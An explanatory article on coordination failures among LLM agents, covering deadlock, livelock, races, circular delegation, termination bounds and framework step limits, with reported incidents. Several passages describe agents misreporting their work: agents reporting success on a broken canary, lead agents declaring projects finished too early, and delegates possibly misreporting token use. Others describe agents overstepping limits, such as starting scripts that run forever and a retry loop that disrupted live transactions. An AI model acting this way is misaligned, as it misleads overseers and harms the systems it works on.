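# Coordination failures in multi-agent LLM systems: circular delegation, contention for shared resources, and how they are detected

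## How LLM agents share work, and the basic kinds of coordination failure

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of programs, each driven by a large language model (LLM), that work on a common task or in a common environment. A coordination failure is a fault in how those programs work together. Even if each program does its own part properly, the group can stall, loop or leave shared files in a state nobody intended. Engineers of operating systems and databases have studied such failures since the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. The term covers accidents among cooperating agents, but not attacks by outsiders or deliberate evasion of oversight.

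### What an agent is, and how agents divide work

An LLM on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. The model picks an action, the program carries it out through a tool (a web search, a shell command, an edit to a file), and the model uses the result to pick the next action. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as LLMs using tools in a loop. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the LLM steps beforehand.

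Whatever an agent reads or does is added to its context, the text that the model sees at each step. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that because the context only grows, a value the agent has read stays there as a fixed premise, even after the real value changes, until the agent reads it again or is told of the change.

LLM agents most often divide work by delegation, in which an orchestrator agent splits a task and gives the pieces to sub-agents. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent starts three to five sub-agents in parallel and waits for all of them to finish before continuing. Running sub-agents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, but one slow sub-agent can hold up the entire system. Anthropic also found that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for)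 as ordinary chats.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, distinguishes delegating a task from handing it off. A manager that calls a specialist as a tool stays responsible for the answer and usually waits for the specialist's result. In a handoff, control moves to the specialist, and the first agent does not wait. For example, a triage agent passes a customer to a billing agent, which is then responsible for the reply.

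Agents can also talk as a group. In the group chat that Microsoft documents for its Agent Framework, an orchestrator picks the next speaker and broadcasts each reply, so every participant has the full conversation. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a looser pattern, in which a manager agent plans the work, assigns it, checks progress after each round and replans when the team stalls. A team of peers is looser still. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding tool, describes teammates that write to one another's mailbox files and pick jobs from a shared task list. They can't pick a job until all the jobs it depends on are complete.

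### What agents share, and what goes wrong

Agents that divide work nearly always share something besides the task, such as files, database tables, documents, or a live cluster of machines. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also count mailboxes, since any agent can change another's mailbox by sending a message. Agents may also compete for locks, which give one agent sole use of a resource until it releases the lock, for a provider's rate limit, which caps requests per minute, and for a budget of tokens or money. An agent that uses up a rate limit may leave the others unable to make requests, even though it damages no data.

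Systems often protect only some of the resources that agents share. In Claude Code's agent teams, a lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at the same time. But Anthropic warns that two teammates editing the same file leads to overwrites, and advises giving each teammate its own set of files.

| Failure | What it means | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Deadlock | Each agent in a group waits for another in the group, so none can proceed. | One agent has locked the database layout and waits for the test files; another has locked the test files and waits for the layout. |
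| Livelock | Agents keep acting and spending but make no progress. | A billing agent and a refunds agent pass one complaint back and forth, each judging it to be the other's job. |
| Starvation | One agent never gets a resource that others keep getting. | Five search agents use up the request limit every minute, and a sixth, which retries less often, never gets through. |
| Race condition | The result depends on the order in which concurrent agents happen to read and write. | Two agents both see that a room is free at ten o'clock, and both book it. |
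| Stale read | An agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. | An agent writes code that calls a function which a second agent has just renamed. |
| Lost update | One agent's write silently erases another's. | Two agents open the same version of a file and fix different functions, and the second to save wipes out the first one's fix. |
| Silent failure | A wrong result raises no error, and the agent reports success. | An agent adds up a sales table while another is halfway through loading it, and files the total as final. |

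The categories overlap. Stale reads and lost updates are both race conditions, and both often occur without producing an error. Starvation is easier to overlook than a deadlock because the system as a whole keeps working.

The renamed function and the erased fix are illustrations from Yang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues recorded a real case on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a canary, a trial copy of one of those services, using whatever version the live service was running. A listed the services before the canary existed. B read the live service's version number before A had repaired that service, and created the canary 6.1 seconds into the run. At 8.2 seconds, A fixed the three services on its list.

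Both agents reported success, but the canary was left on the bad version, ready to receive live traffic. A's final check found the new canary, but A judged it to be outside its assignment. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended on the good version. Database researchers call a concurrent run serializable if its outcome matches that of running the participants one at a time in some order, and this run was not serializable. Giving the agents separate territories would not have helped, because they never wrote to the same object. One trace can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that such failures can occur without a mistake by either agent.

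### Four conditions for deadlock

Deadlock has the oldest and most exact theory of these failures. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, a 1971 survey of the problem in operating systems, listed four conditions that all hold whenever tasks deadlock over resources:

1. Mutual exclusion: tasks claim exclusive control of the resources they need.
2. Hold and wait: a task keeps what it already has while it waits for more. (The 1971 paper names this the "wait for" condition.)
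3. No preemption: nothing can take a resource from a task by force before the task has finished with it.
4. Circular wait: there is a closed chain of tasks in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

Deadlock requires all four conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. Coffman and colleagues report three ways to do this. Each task can request everything it needs at once, though this leaves resources idle for long periods. A task whose request fails can release what it holds and start requesting again, which works well only if its state is easy to save and restore. Or all tasks can request resources in one fixed order, which prevents a circular wait.

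Preemption also has drawbacks, and they treat it as effectively never worthwhile when taking a resource destroys work already done. This is often the case with agents. Taking a file from an agent mid-edit can waste minutes of paid computation, and if the agent has been changing a live cluster, its changes have already taken effect.

The fourth condition can be drawn as a closed loop of requests. If there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, a loop is necessary and sufficient for deadlock. If a resource has interchangeable copies, a loop is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Suppose a team has two identical test servers and one database lock. Agent A holds a server and is waiting for the lock, while agent B holds the lock and is waiting for a server. These requests form a loop, but if a third agent is about to finish with the other server, B will get it,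 complete its work and release the lock to A.

### Three agents, two graphs

An agent may be waiting for a resource, such as a file or a machine, or for another agent's answer. *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, by Chandy, Haas and Misra, gives separate models for deadlocks over resources and deadlocks over communication.

Suppose agent A writes the server code for a web application, B designs the database, and C builds the pages that users see. A needs the table layout from B, B needs C to say what data the pages will show, and C needs the list of server addresses from A. Each agent sends its question and waits for the answer before continuing.

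The wait-for graph has an arrow from each blocked agent to the agent it is currently waiting for. Here the arrows form a cycle, A → B → C → A, and no agent can proceed. The four conditions for deadlock hold if an answer counts as the resource: only B can supply the layout, A holds its unfinished address list while it waits, no other agent can take that list before A finishes it, and the waits form a cycle. If A sent C even a provisional list, all three could continue. The cycle proves deadlock only because each agent can get the answer it needs from just one other agent. If A could also get the layout from a fourth, idle agent, the three arrows would still form a cycle, but A would soon resume work.

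The same three agents can also fail when they hand work over without waiting. Suppose a user reports that an address field is missing. A classifies this as a database problem and hands it to B, B classifies it as a problem with the pages and hands it to C, and C classifies it as a server problem and hands it back to A. One agent is always busy and none is blocked, so the wait-for graph has no arrows, and a program that searches it for cycles will not detect the problem. This is called livelock, and it uses more tokens than deadlock. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history and every agent reads the whole history, then *n* turns involve reading 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, or about five million for a hundred turns.

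In a variant between these two, C's request to A starts a new copy of A instead of reaching the one that is waiting. That copy can ask a new B, which can ask a new C. The chain of waiting agents then keeps growing without forming a loop, and the newest copy keeps using tokens.

All three cases can be described with a delegation graph, which has an arrow from each agent to every agent it can give work to. This graph is part of the system's design and normally stays fixed during a run, while the wait-for graph changes from moment to moment. In all three cases the delegation graph contains the cycle A → B → C → A. Without such a cycle, every chain of handoffs must end, and agents that wait only for work they have delegated cannot deadlock. Agents that also wait for locks can deadlock even without a cycle in the delegation graph. For example, two sub-agents under one orchestrator that cannot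 delegate to each other will deadlock if each locks one of two files and then requests the file the other has locked.

A cycle in the delegation graph can cause problems, but it is not itself a fault, and many useful arrangements need one. In Microsoft's sample group chat, a copywriter agent proposes a slogan for an electric car, a reviewer agent objects that the wording is too abstract, the copywriter revises it, and the reviewer approves. Passing the work back and forth improves the slogan. The sample also caps the conversation at five turns in case the reviewer never approves.

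### How agents differ from ordinary concurrent programs

Experienced database engineers can handle most of these problems with locks, transactions and other concurrency control tools. Agents don't fit the assumptions behind those tools as well, most clearly because they take so long between actions. Yang and colleagues note that a tool call finishes in milliseconds, while the model's reasoning between calls takes seconds to minutes. Anything the agent has read can go out of date in that time. If other agents change a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that a change lands between an agent's read and its write *t* minutes later is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). That chance is about one in 120,000 for a program that takes five milliseconds, and 26% for an agent that thinks for three minutes. Locking the file for those three minutes removes the risk but makes other agents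 that need the file wait.

An agent's behavior is also hard to predict. A programmer can read ordinary code and check that it always takes its locks in the same order. An agent's next step comes from a model, and Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, so a test in which C answers the user's complaint is weak evidence that C will not pass it to A next time. Developers can write the locking order into the prompt, but Yang and colleagues consider the guarantees from such instructions limited and brittle.

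An agent also cannot list at the start everything it will need, as the first of the 1971 remedies requires. Lyu and colleagues observe that agents read broadly, searching entire code repositories and listing everything in a cluster to find the few items that matter. Reserving all of that would shut out most of the team. It would also be largely unnecessary, since most overlaps are harmless. For example, a new line in a log file that an agent once scanned usually doesn't affect its plan. Whether a change matters depends on what the agent was trying to do, which a lock manager doesn't record.

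It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent is stuck. An operating system tracks which of its processes are blocked, but an agent that is making no progress can go on calling tools and writing sensible-looking messages. Anthropic's early research agents did this when they searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. Finished work can also look unfinished. In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate sometimes finishes a task but fails to mark it complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. Anthropic advises users to check whether the work is done and, if so, to correct the task list by hand.

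## Reports from working systems: locks, loops and bills

Most public evidence of coordination failures comes from companies and researchers describing their own systems. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has given the most detailed account. In 2026 it published two posts about an experiment in which hundreds of agents wrote a web browser from scratch.

### Twenty agents and one lock

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design in which all agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

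Some agents held the lock too long or never released it. Others failed while holding it, requested it when they already had it, or changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer account of the same work, puts the output at one to three agents' worth. More prompting did not help, and when Cursor gave the agents a tool for waiting on one another's work, they rarely used it.

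These faults need different remedies. An agent that never releases a lock blocks all the others without any circular wait, so a search for cycles would miss the fault. An agent that requests a lock it already holds may wait for itself, a deadlock involving only one agent. An agent that writes without the lock can erase another's update, because a lock protects a file only if every writer has to take it.

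The slowdown can be used to estimate roughly how long the agents held the lock. Suppose each round of work takes an agent *T* minutes, and the agent holds the lock for *s* of them. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the team can finish at most one round every *s* minutes, which is the output of *T*/*s* agents working alone. The team had the output of two or three agents, so each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time, unless stalled agents caused some of the waiting. If each had held the lock for two seconds in a ten-minute round, the limit would have been the output of 300 agents, so Cursor's agents were probably holding the lock while they reasoned about what to do next.

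Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, a standard database technique. Any agent could read the file at any time, but the system rejected a write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This prevents lost updates without making agents wait for a lock. Lin found it simpler and more robust, but with no agent in charge, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and work continued for long periods without progress. The result resembled livelock, but better locking could not have fixed it because the changes were valid.

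Separate roles worked better. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and worker agents carried them out without talking to one another. Cursor needed several attempts to get this right:

- A lead agent that waited for all its workers ran at the speed of the slowest.
- A lead agent that planned, reviewed and merged as well as supervising had too many jobs. It would stop starting workers, do the work itself or declare the project finished too early.
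- An "integrator" agent that checked and merged all the work became a bottleneck, with hundreds of workers queuing at one gate.

In the final design, a planner can create sub-planners for parts of the project. Each worker has its own copy of the code and reports once, to the planner that requested the task. This system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour and made 10 million tool calls in a week.

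Agents still sometimes edited the same file. Cursor allowed this, expecting the code to stabilize as other agents made repairs. When Cursor had earlier required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and interfered with one another's work. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant without this requirement, but gives no figure. Ordinary programming tools also caused some of the contention. At one stage many agents were running the same command at once in Git, which stores versions of code and uses its own shared locks.

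Cursor logged every agent message, system action and command output with a timestamp, and could replay whole sessions. Because it sells coding agents, it also has little reason to invent failures like these. But Lin does not say how many runs failed or how often agents misused the lock. Cursor also changed its prompts, models and instructions during the work, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the separate roles. In the first post, Lin rates the prompts as more important than the models or the software around them.

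### A conversation that lasted nine days

Researchers have also watched agents get stuck in conversation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, chat server access and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them.

The study of loops began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. A user had actually been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. On a busy chat server, a loop that a person keeps going can look just like one that runs by itself, and telling them apart requires a record of what triggered each message.

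The researchers then tried to cause a real loop, in four ways:

1. They asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
2. They asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file, so that every check would change it. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever, and reported that the setup was complete.
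3. They asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
4. They told both agents to answer each message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

Only the fourth attempt produced a lasting loop between agents, and its instructions gave the agents no reason to stop. That attempt shows that two agents can keep such an exchange going for days, but it provides little evidence of how often one starts by accident. Shapira and colleagues class it as an attack because the person who started it did not own the agents. As less predictable side effects, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

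The loop used about 280 tokens an hour. At $15 per million tokens, the whole nine days would have cost 90 cents, so a spending alert would not have caught it.

### Two expensive loops

Two other reported loops cost tens of thousands of dollars, but one involved only a single agent. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a global financial-services company used to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent could read and write the company's billing databases directly. It came across a corrupted null (an empty value), and the tool it called to format the record failed, so it kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

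Churchill attributes the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security company, Mandiant, that draws on field observations by Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group. Pogorelec's news article about the report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), also describes a single agent. No second agent was waiting or replying, so this was a runaway retry, not a multi-agent loop or any other coordination failure.

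The figures imply more than four calls a second, at up to $3.33 each. A model that reasons for several seconds between calls could not work that fast one call at a time, so either the agent sent many calls in parallel or much of the traffic went to services other than the model. Churchill mentions bursts of paid calls but does not say which service charged for them. The company is also unnamed, which makes the details hard for outsiders to check.

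The other story does involve several agents, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A team used four agents, built with the LangChain toolkit, to help users research market data. One agent asked another for help, and the second asked the first for clarification. The exchange reportedly ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and cost $47,000.

Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a post on the blogging site Medium, which the news outlet Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies the engineer who published it as Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) credits the account to GetOnStack, a company then developing a multi-agent platform with built-in spending limits. The account is the only known first-hand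 source for the story, and ZenML warns that it also promotes GetOnStack's platform.

The reported weekly costs do not add up to $47,000 either. In *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed repost, Data Party THU reports that the cost rose from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth. ZenML gives $891 for the second week and $6,240 for the third. The four weeks total $25,658, which leaves $21,342 unexplained. The timing is also odd, because costs had already risen sevenfold by the second week. If the eleven-day loop ended in the fourth week, it began no earlier than the second half of the second, and if it ran to the end of the fourth, it began in the third. Another fault on GetOnStack's list may have contributed. Agents that reloaded entire sets of documentation for every request cost $1,350 a day instead of the expected $30.

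Retellings have added details. According to Anhaia, the Medium post mentioned only four LangChain agents, and Tech Startups gave them the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary. Anhaia's own version has the verifier repeatedly asking the analyzer to clarify "section 3.2". freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop*, a programming tutorial, treats the incident as established and dates it to November 2025. But Tech Startups had the story by then, so that date can't be right if GetOnStack spent six weeks rebuilding its infrastructure before telling the story, as ZenML's summary suggests.

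These articles all repeat one company's account, and none reproduces an invoice or a trace. Two agents could certainly get stuck this way, since each was answering a reasonable request. But the $47,000 figure is anecdotal, so it isn't a reliable measure of what such loops cost.

Even better records of incidents like these would not give a failure rate without a count of the similar systems that ran without trouble over the same period. Failures that cost money are also more likely to be publicized. A runaway loop shows up on the next invoice, but no one may ever notice that one agent erased an edit from another's file. Companies that sell spending limits benefit from publicizing runaway loops and have much less reason to look for lost edits.

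### Sorting failed runs

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by collecting the runs themselves. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 200 traces from seven open-source systems and sorted the failures into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

The study began with more than 150 traces from five of the systems, using tasks that each system was meant to handle. Traces across the study averaged over 15,000 lines. Annotators labeled failures without a fixed list of categories and continued until further traces produced no new kinds of failure. This took each annotator more than 20 hours.

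Three annotators then labeled the same traces separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.24 on the first five traces. The annotators redefined, split, merged and dropped categories over further rounds until it reached 0.88. Newcomers might agree less, because these annotators had spent hours settling their disagreements together. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model label traces. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and 0.79 on systems and tasks not used to build the scheme.

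MAST has fourteen kinds of failure in three groups. Problems with the specification of the task or system made up 41.8% of the failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and faulty checking of the result 21.3%. These are shares of the failures found, not of runs, and they depend on how the annotators defined the categories. Another chart in the same version of the paper gives 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4% for the three groups.

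The middle group is a poor measure of the share of coordination failures. It includes agents that withhold information, ignore one another or fail to ask for clarification, but also mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can happen to an agent working alone. Repeating steps and not knowing when to stop can both keep a loop going, but they are in the specification group, and a single agent can do both too. All the traces came from multi-agent systems, so they can't show how many of the failures would have happened with only one agent.

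None of the fourteen kinds of failure is a deadlock, a race condition, a stale read or a lost update. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because they could seldom occur in some of the systems. For example, MetaGPT works like an assembly line, and ChatDev takes a program through design, coding and testing in turn, so their agents seldom write to the same file at the same time.

The models were also much weaker than today's. Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, depending on the system and the benchmark. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, because many stem from how the agents are organized. They tested this by rewriting role descriptions and changing how agents were connected. The best reported gain was 15.6% for ChatDev, which still left it unreliable. A later revision of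 the study expanded the collection to more than 1,600 traces.

### Counting bug reports

Issue trackers, the public pages where users and developers report problems with a program, offer a much larger sample. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects. Each project had at least 3,000 stars (bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub), ten contributors and 100 closed issues.

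Most of the issues had nothing to do with agents working together. Some asked for access to a chat channel, and others described a fault in a single agent. To see how well a model could filter them, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 classify 500 randomly chosen issues, and two of them classified the same issues by hand. The humans found 102 multi-agent issues and the model found 110. Those totals, together with the 48 disagreements between model and humans, determine the full breakdown:

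| | Model: multi-agent | Model: other | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Humans: multi-agent | 82 | 20 | 102 |
| Humans: other | 28 | 370 | 398 |
| Total | 110 | 390 | 500 |

The model's labels matched the humans' on 90.4% of the issues, compared with 79.6% for labeling every issue "other". The model missed a fifth of the multi-agent issues, and a quarter of the issues it labeled multi-agent were about something else. It tended to miss issues that were recognizable as multi-agent only from context, and to wrongly include issues that just used the vocabulary. A keyword search for "agent" or "loop" would probably make both mistakes more often.

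After filtering with a model and by hand, Rehman and colleagues kept 944 issues. Problems with orchestration and execution were the most common type. The most frequent causes were faults in the workflow, tool connections and memory, and the most common solution was to improve the workflow.

This ranking does not give a share for coordination failures as concurrency researchers define them. The paper's example of an orchestration problem comes from CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. A manager agent passed a structured record to a tool interface that expected plain text. A type checker could catch this interface fault without any analysis of deadlocks or races.

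The 944 issues do not give a rate either. They make up 4.1% of all the issues collected, while such issues made up 20.4% of the hand-labeled sample, so the final selection must have been far stricter. The proportion also varied widely between projects. The researchers kept 142 of the 1,354 issues from Google's Agent Development Kit for Python (10.5%), but only 6 of the 2,216 from Activepieces, a workflow automation platform (0.3%). Part of that gap is probably due to the projects' different purposes.

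Closed issues are also a selective record. A bug that nobody could reproduce or fix may still be open, and bugs that depend on timing are hard to reproduce. Problems that nobody notices go unreported. In the Kubernetes case that Lyu and colleagues recorded, an operator who trusted the two agents' reports of success would have had no reason to open an issue.

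## When delegation forms a loop, and what guarantees that it ends

Ash and Flux kept talking for nine days because a person had told them to answer every message with a question. Circular delegation, in which a task returns to an agent or role that has already had it, can also start without unusual instructions.

### How a task comes back

Suppose a customer's login fails halfway through a payment and the shop charges the customer twice. The billing agent's instructions are to handle charges and pass technical faults to support. The support agent's instructions are to handle faults and pass anything about charges to billing. Billing notices the failed login and sends the complaint to support, which notices the double charge and sends it back. Both agents have followed their instructions, because the complaint includes a problem that each is told to pass to the other.

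A loop can also involve just one role. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes an agent that gives its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt. The sub-agent is then in the same position as its parent and is likely to delegate for the same reason, so the chain grows without any agent doing the work.

A worker and a reviewer can get stuck undoing each other's changes. Suppose the worker adds checks for bad input to a function, and the reviewer, which is instructed to keep functions short, deletes them. The tests fail, so the worker puts the checks back. Each change looks like progress to the agent making it. Microsoft's copywriter and reviewer could settle on a slogan because some slogan satisfied both, but there may be no version of this function that both agents would accept.

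### Why the agents may not notice

A sub-agent usually starts with a fresh context. In Volt, Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, a sub-agent's intermediate steps stay private and only its final answer goes back to the parent. This leaves the parent more room to plan, but it also means the tenth agent in a chain may see exactly what the first one saw, with no sign that nine others have already passed the task on.

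Handoffs can preserve more of the history. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the next agent receives the full transcript by default, so its model could detect that a task has come back. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to the Python version, describes ways to filter the transcript or collapse it into a single message. Either can remove the evidence of a loop.

Rewording also hides repetition. "Fix the missing address field" may become "add an address column to the customer table" and then "show the address on the profile page". A program that compares requests word for word will treat these as three different tasks. A looser comparison can report a loop where there is none, for example when ten sub-agents have nearly identical requests because each is checking one of ten similar files. Rewriting can hide repetition in files too. If the worker restores its deleted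 checks exactly, a comparison with earlier versions will reveal the repetition, but if it writes them afresh, the file will be new every time.

### What makes a chain end

Telling agents to stop when the work is done does not guarantee that they will, because a model decides whether it is done. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a bound as effective only if it stops the loop regardless of the model's output.

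Programmers prove that a loop ends by finding a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink forever. The same method works for delegation if every task has a whole number, and any task an agent passes on has a smaller number than the task it received. A chain that starts at *n* then has at most *n* delegations, because the number falls by at least one each time and cannot go below zero.

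A shrinking quantity guarantees that delegation ends only if it can't keep shrinking forever. If each agent keeps half of its work and delegates the rest, the first passes on 1/2 of the original task, the second 1/4, and the third 1/8, but the amount never reaches zero. Mathematicians call an ordering well-founded if it rules out such endless descents. Whole numbers from zero up have this property, but fractions don't.

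Even if every chain ends, the job can be very large. If each agent may start five sub-agents and chains may be four delegations long, the job can involve 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents. Each agent also needs a limit on its own loop of model calls.

With a **depth or hop counter**, the system stores a number with the task, lowers it by one at each delegation or handoff, and refuses to pass the task on once the number reaches zero. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a similar counter for ordinary workflows on an app-building platform. It counts how many times in a row workflows schedule themselves or one another, so two workflows that keep scheduling each other also reach the limit.

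A depth counter guarantees that delegation chains end if software outside the model keeps the count and enforces the limit. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) attaches a contract to each delegated task, and the sample contract sets a maximum delegation depth of two. The software only records this limit, and Prakash leaves enforcement to future work.

Every model call uses at least one token, so a fixed token budget shared across a job must eventually run out if the calls continue. If the system checks the balance before each call, the budget, unlike a depth counter, limits every branch of the job and any loop inside a single agent.

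In Prakash's design, the delegating side checks the token budget only when the result comes back. In one example, a delegate with a limit of 6,000 tokens uses 8,200 before the system reports a violation. If a delegate never returns a result, the check never runs. Prakash also notes that delegates can misreport their token use, so this kind of budget depends partly on accurate reporting.

A shared budget is itself a shared resource, so it is subject to race conditions. If two agents both read that 1,000 tokens remain and each uses all of them, the team exceeds its budget. The system can prevent this by reserving the tokens for each call in one indivisible step before the call begins.

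With a **list of ancestors**, the system records every agent that has held the task and refuses to pass it to any of them again. Each delegation reduces the number of agents not yet on the list, so a chain among six agents has at most five delegations. The list would stop the billing complaint the first time support tried to send it back, whereas a depth counter would let the complaint circulate until the counter reached its limit.

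The list has to name roles, because if each delegation starts a new copy of an agent under a new name, no name will ever repeat. The list also prevents useful returns, such as a reviewer sending a draft back to its author. Developers could allow an agent to receive a second, different task, but then delegation is no longer guaranteed to end, because the same task can be reworded indefinitely. Prakash's protocol already records which delegates have handled a result, and Prakash suggests using the length of that record to enforce the depth limit.

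### The rule in LCM

Under Ehrlich and Blackman's rule, a sub-agent in Volt must state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it is keeping before it can delegate to another sub-agent. If it cannot name anything it is keeping, Volt rejects the request and tells it to do the work itself. They argue that each level therefore has strictly less responsibility than the one above, so the chain must end and Volt needs no depth limit.

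The rule is well suited to stopping an agent from passing on its whole task unchanged, and it lets a large task be delegated through as many levels as it needs. But it relies on the model's honesty and judgment, because the model writes both statements and the design includes no measure of work to confirm that the delegated part is smaller. An agent could comply by naming only "reviewing the result" as the work it keeps and delegating everything else.

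Delegation can still go on forever even if every agent truthfully reports that it is keeping some of the work. In the earlier example of three agents building a web application, this happens if each request starts a new copy of an agent. A keeps the server code, B the table layout and C the pages, and each delegates only the question it needs answered. The chain never ends because the tasks depend on one another in a circle.

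The rule exempts the root agent, which can add only one unchecked level, and read-only exploration agents, which cannot start sub-agents. The exemption for parallel work is harder to defend. Ehrlich and Blackman reason that splitting a task among siblings does not create a nested chain, but it does if the siblings can split their own tasks again.

Volt allows this in at least one case. Its Agentic-Map tool starts a sub-agent for each item in a list, and those sub-agents can use the same tool. Ehrlich and Blackman have not seen this cause infinite recursion. They think that is probably because each level works on something smaller, such as a repository and then its files, though nothing in the design requires it to.

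Volt's evaluation also showed no runaway delegation, but it hardly tested the rule. It used OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about long texts, and Volt handled the longer ones mainly by sending each item to a separate model call that had no tools and so could not delegate. The evaluation also included no comparison with the rule switched off, so the absence of loops can't be attributed to the rule. Adding a depth counter as a backstop would create almost no overhead.

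### Limits in the main frameworks

Most agent frameworks have a built-in limit, but they count different things. OpenAI's SDK limits the number of turns. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call together with any tool calls it leads to, and OpenAI's *Running agents* for JavaScript gives the default limit as 10. A handoff switches to another agent within the same loop and does not reset the count.

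This default would end the loop in which A, B and C pass around the address complaint. If they did nothing but pass it on, the run would end after ten turns, with A taking its fourth turn last. If each turn again added 1,000 tokens to the history, the agents would have read 55,000 tokens in total.

When a run hits the limit, the SDK raises an error, and the user can lose finished work. In a forum post titled *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reported being unable to retrieve the last tool result even though some of the work seemed complete. The JavaScript version can now attach the state of the run to the error. In the Python version, developers can have the run return a prepared answer instead, such as a message that the agent could not finish. This works well for a human reader, but a calling agent may mistake the message for an ordinary result or delegate the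 task again.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as graphs, limits the number of steps a graph can run. In LangChain's example, nodes A and B take turns under a limit of four, so the graph runs A, B, A and B, then raises an error. LangChain advises developers who didn't expect the error to look for a cycle, and suggests a higher limit, such as 1,000, if the graph is just complex. Developers can't tell from the error alone which of these applies.

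LangChain's step limit counts rounds of tool calls as well as model calls. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, explained from the source code that a round of parallel tool calls counts as one step, however many calls it contains. A run with *N* model calls takes one step to start, *N* for the model and *N* − 1 for the rounds of tools between them, or 2*N* in all, so nirgi's run took about 34 steps.

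By this count, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls. If a developer adds a hook that runs as its own step before every model call, the total becomes 3*N*, and the same limit allows only 16.

LangGraph's current default recursion limit is unclear. LangChain's *recursion_limit*, a reference page for LangChain's core library, gives 25, and LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* calls 25 the LangGraph default as well. But krishnaik.in's *LangGraph*, a tutorial for version 1.2, describes a default so high that a sensible program never reaches it. A limit of 25 does not fit that description, because it would have stopped nirgi's successful run. Developers can set the limit themselves instead of relying on the default.

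The LangGraph error also discards the unfinished result unless the developer has saved it during the run. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps, which a graph can check to stop early and return the partial result.

### How nested limits multiply

A limit on how many calls each agent makes can allow far more calls in total than the limit itself. Suppose each agent may make at most ten calls. A coordinator can then start 10 specialists, each specialist can start 10 helpers, and each helper can make 10 calls of its own. The system can therefore make 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 calls without any agent exceeding its limit.

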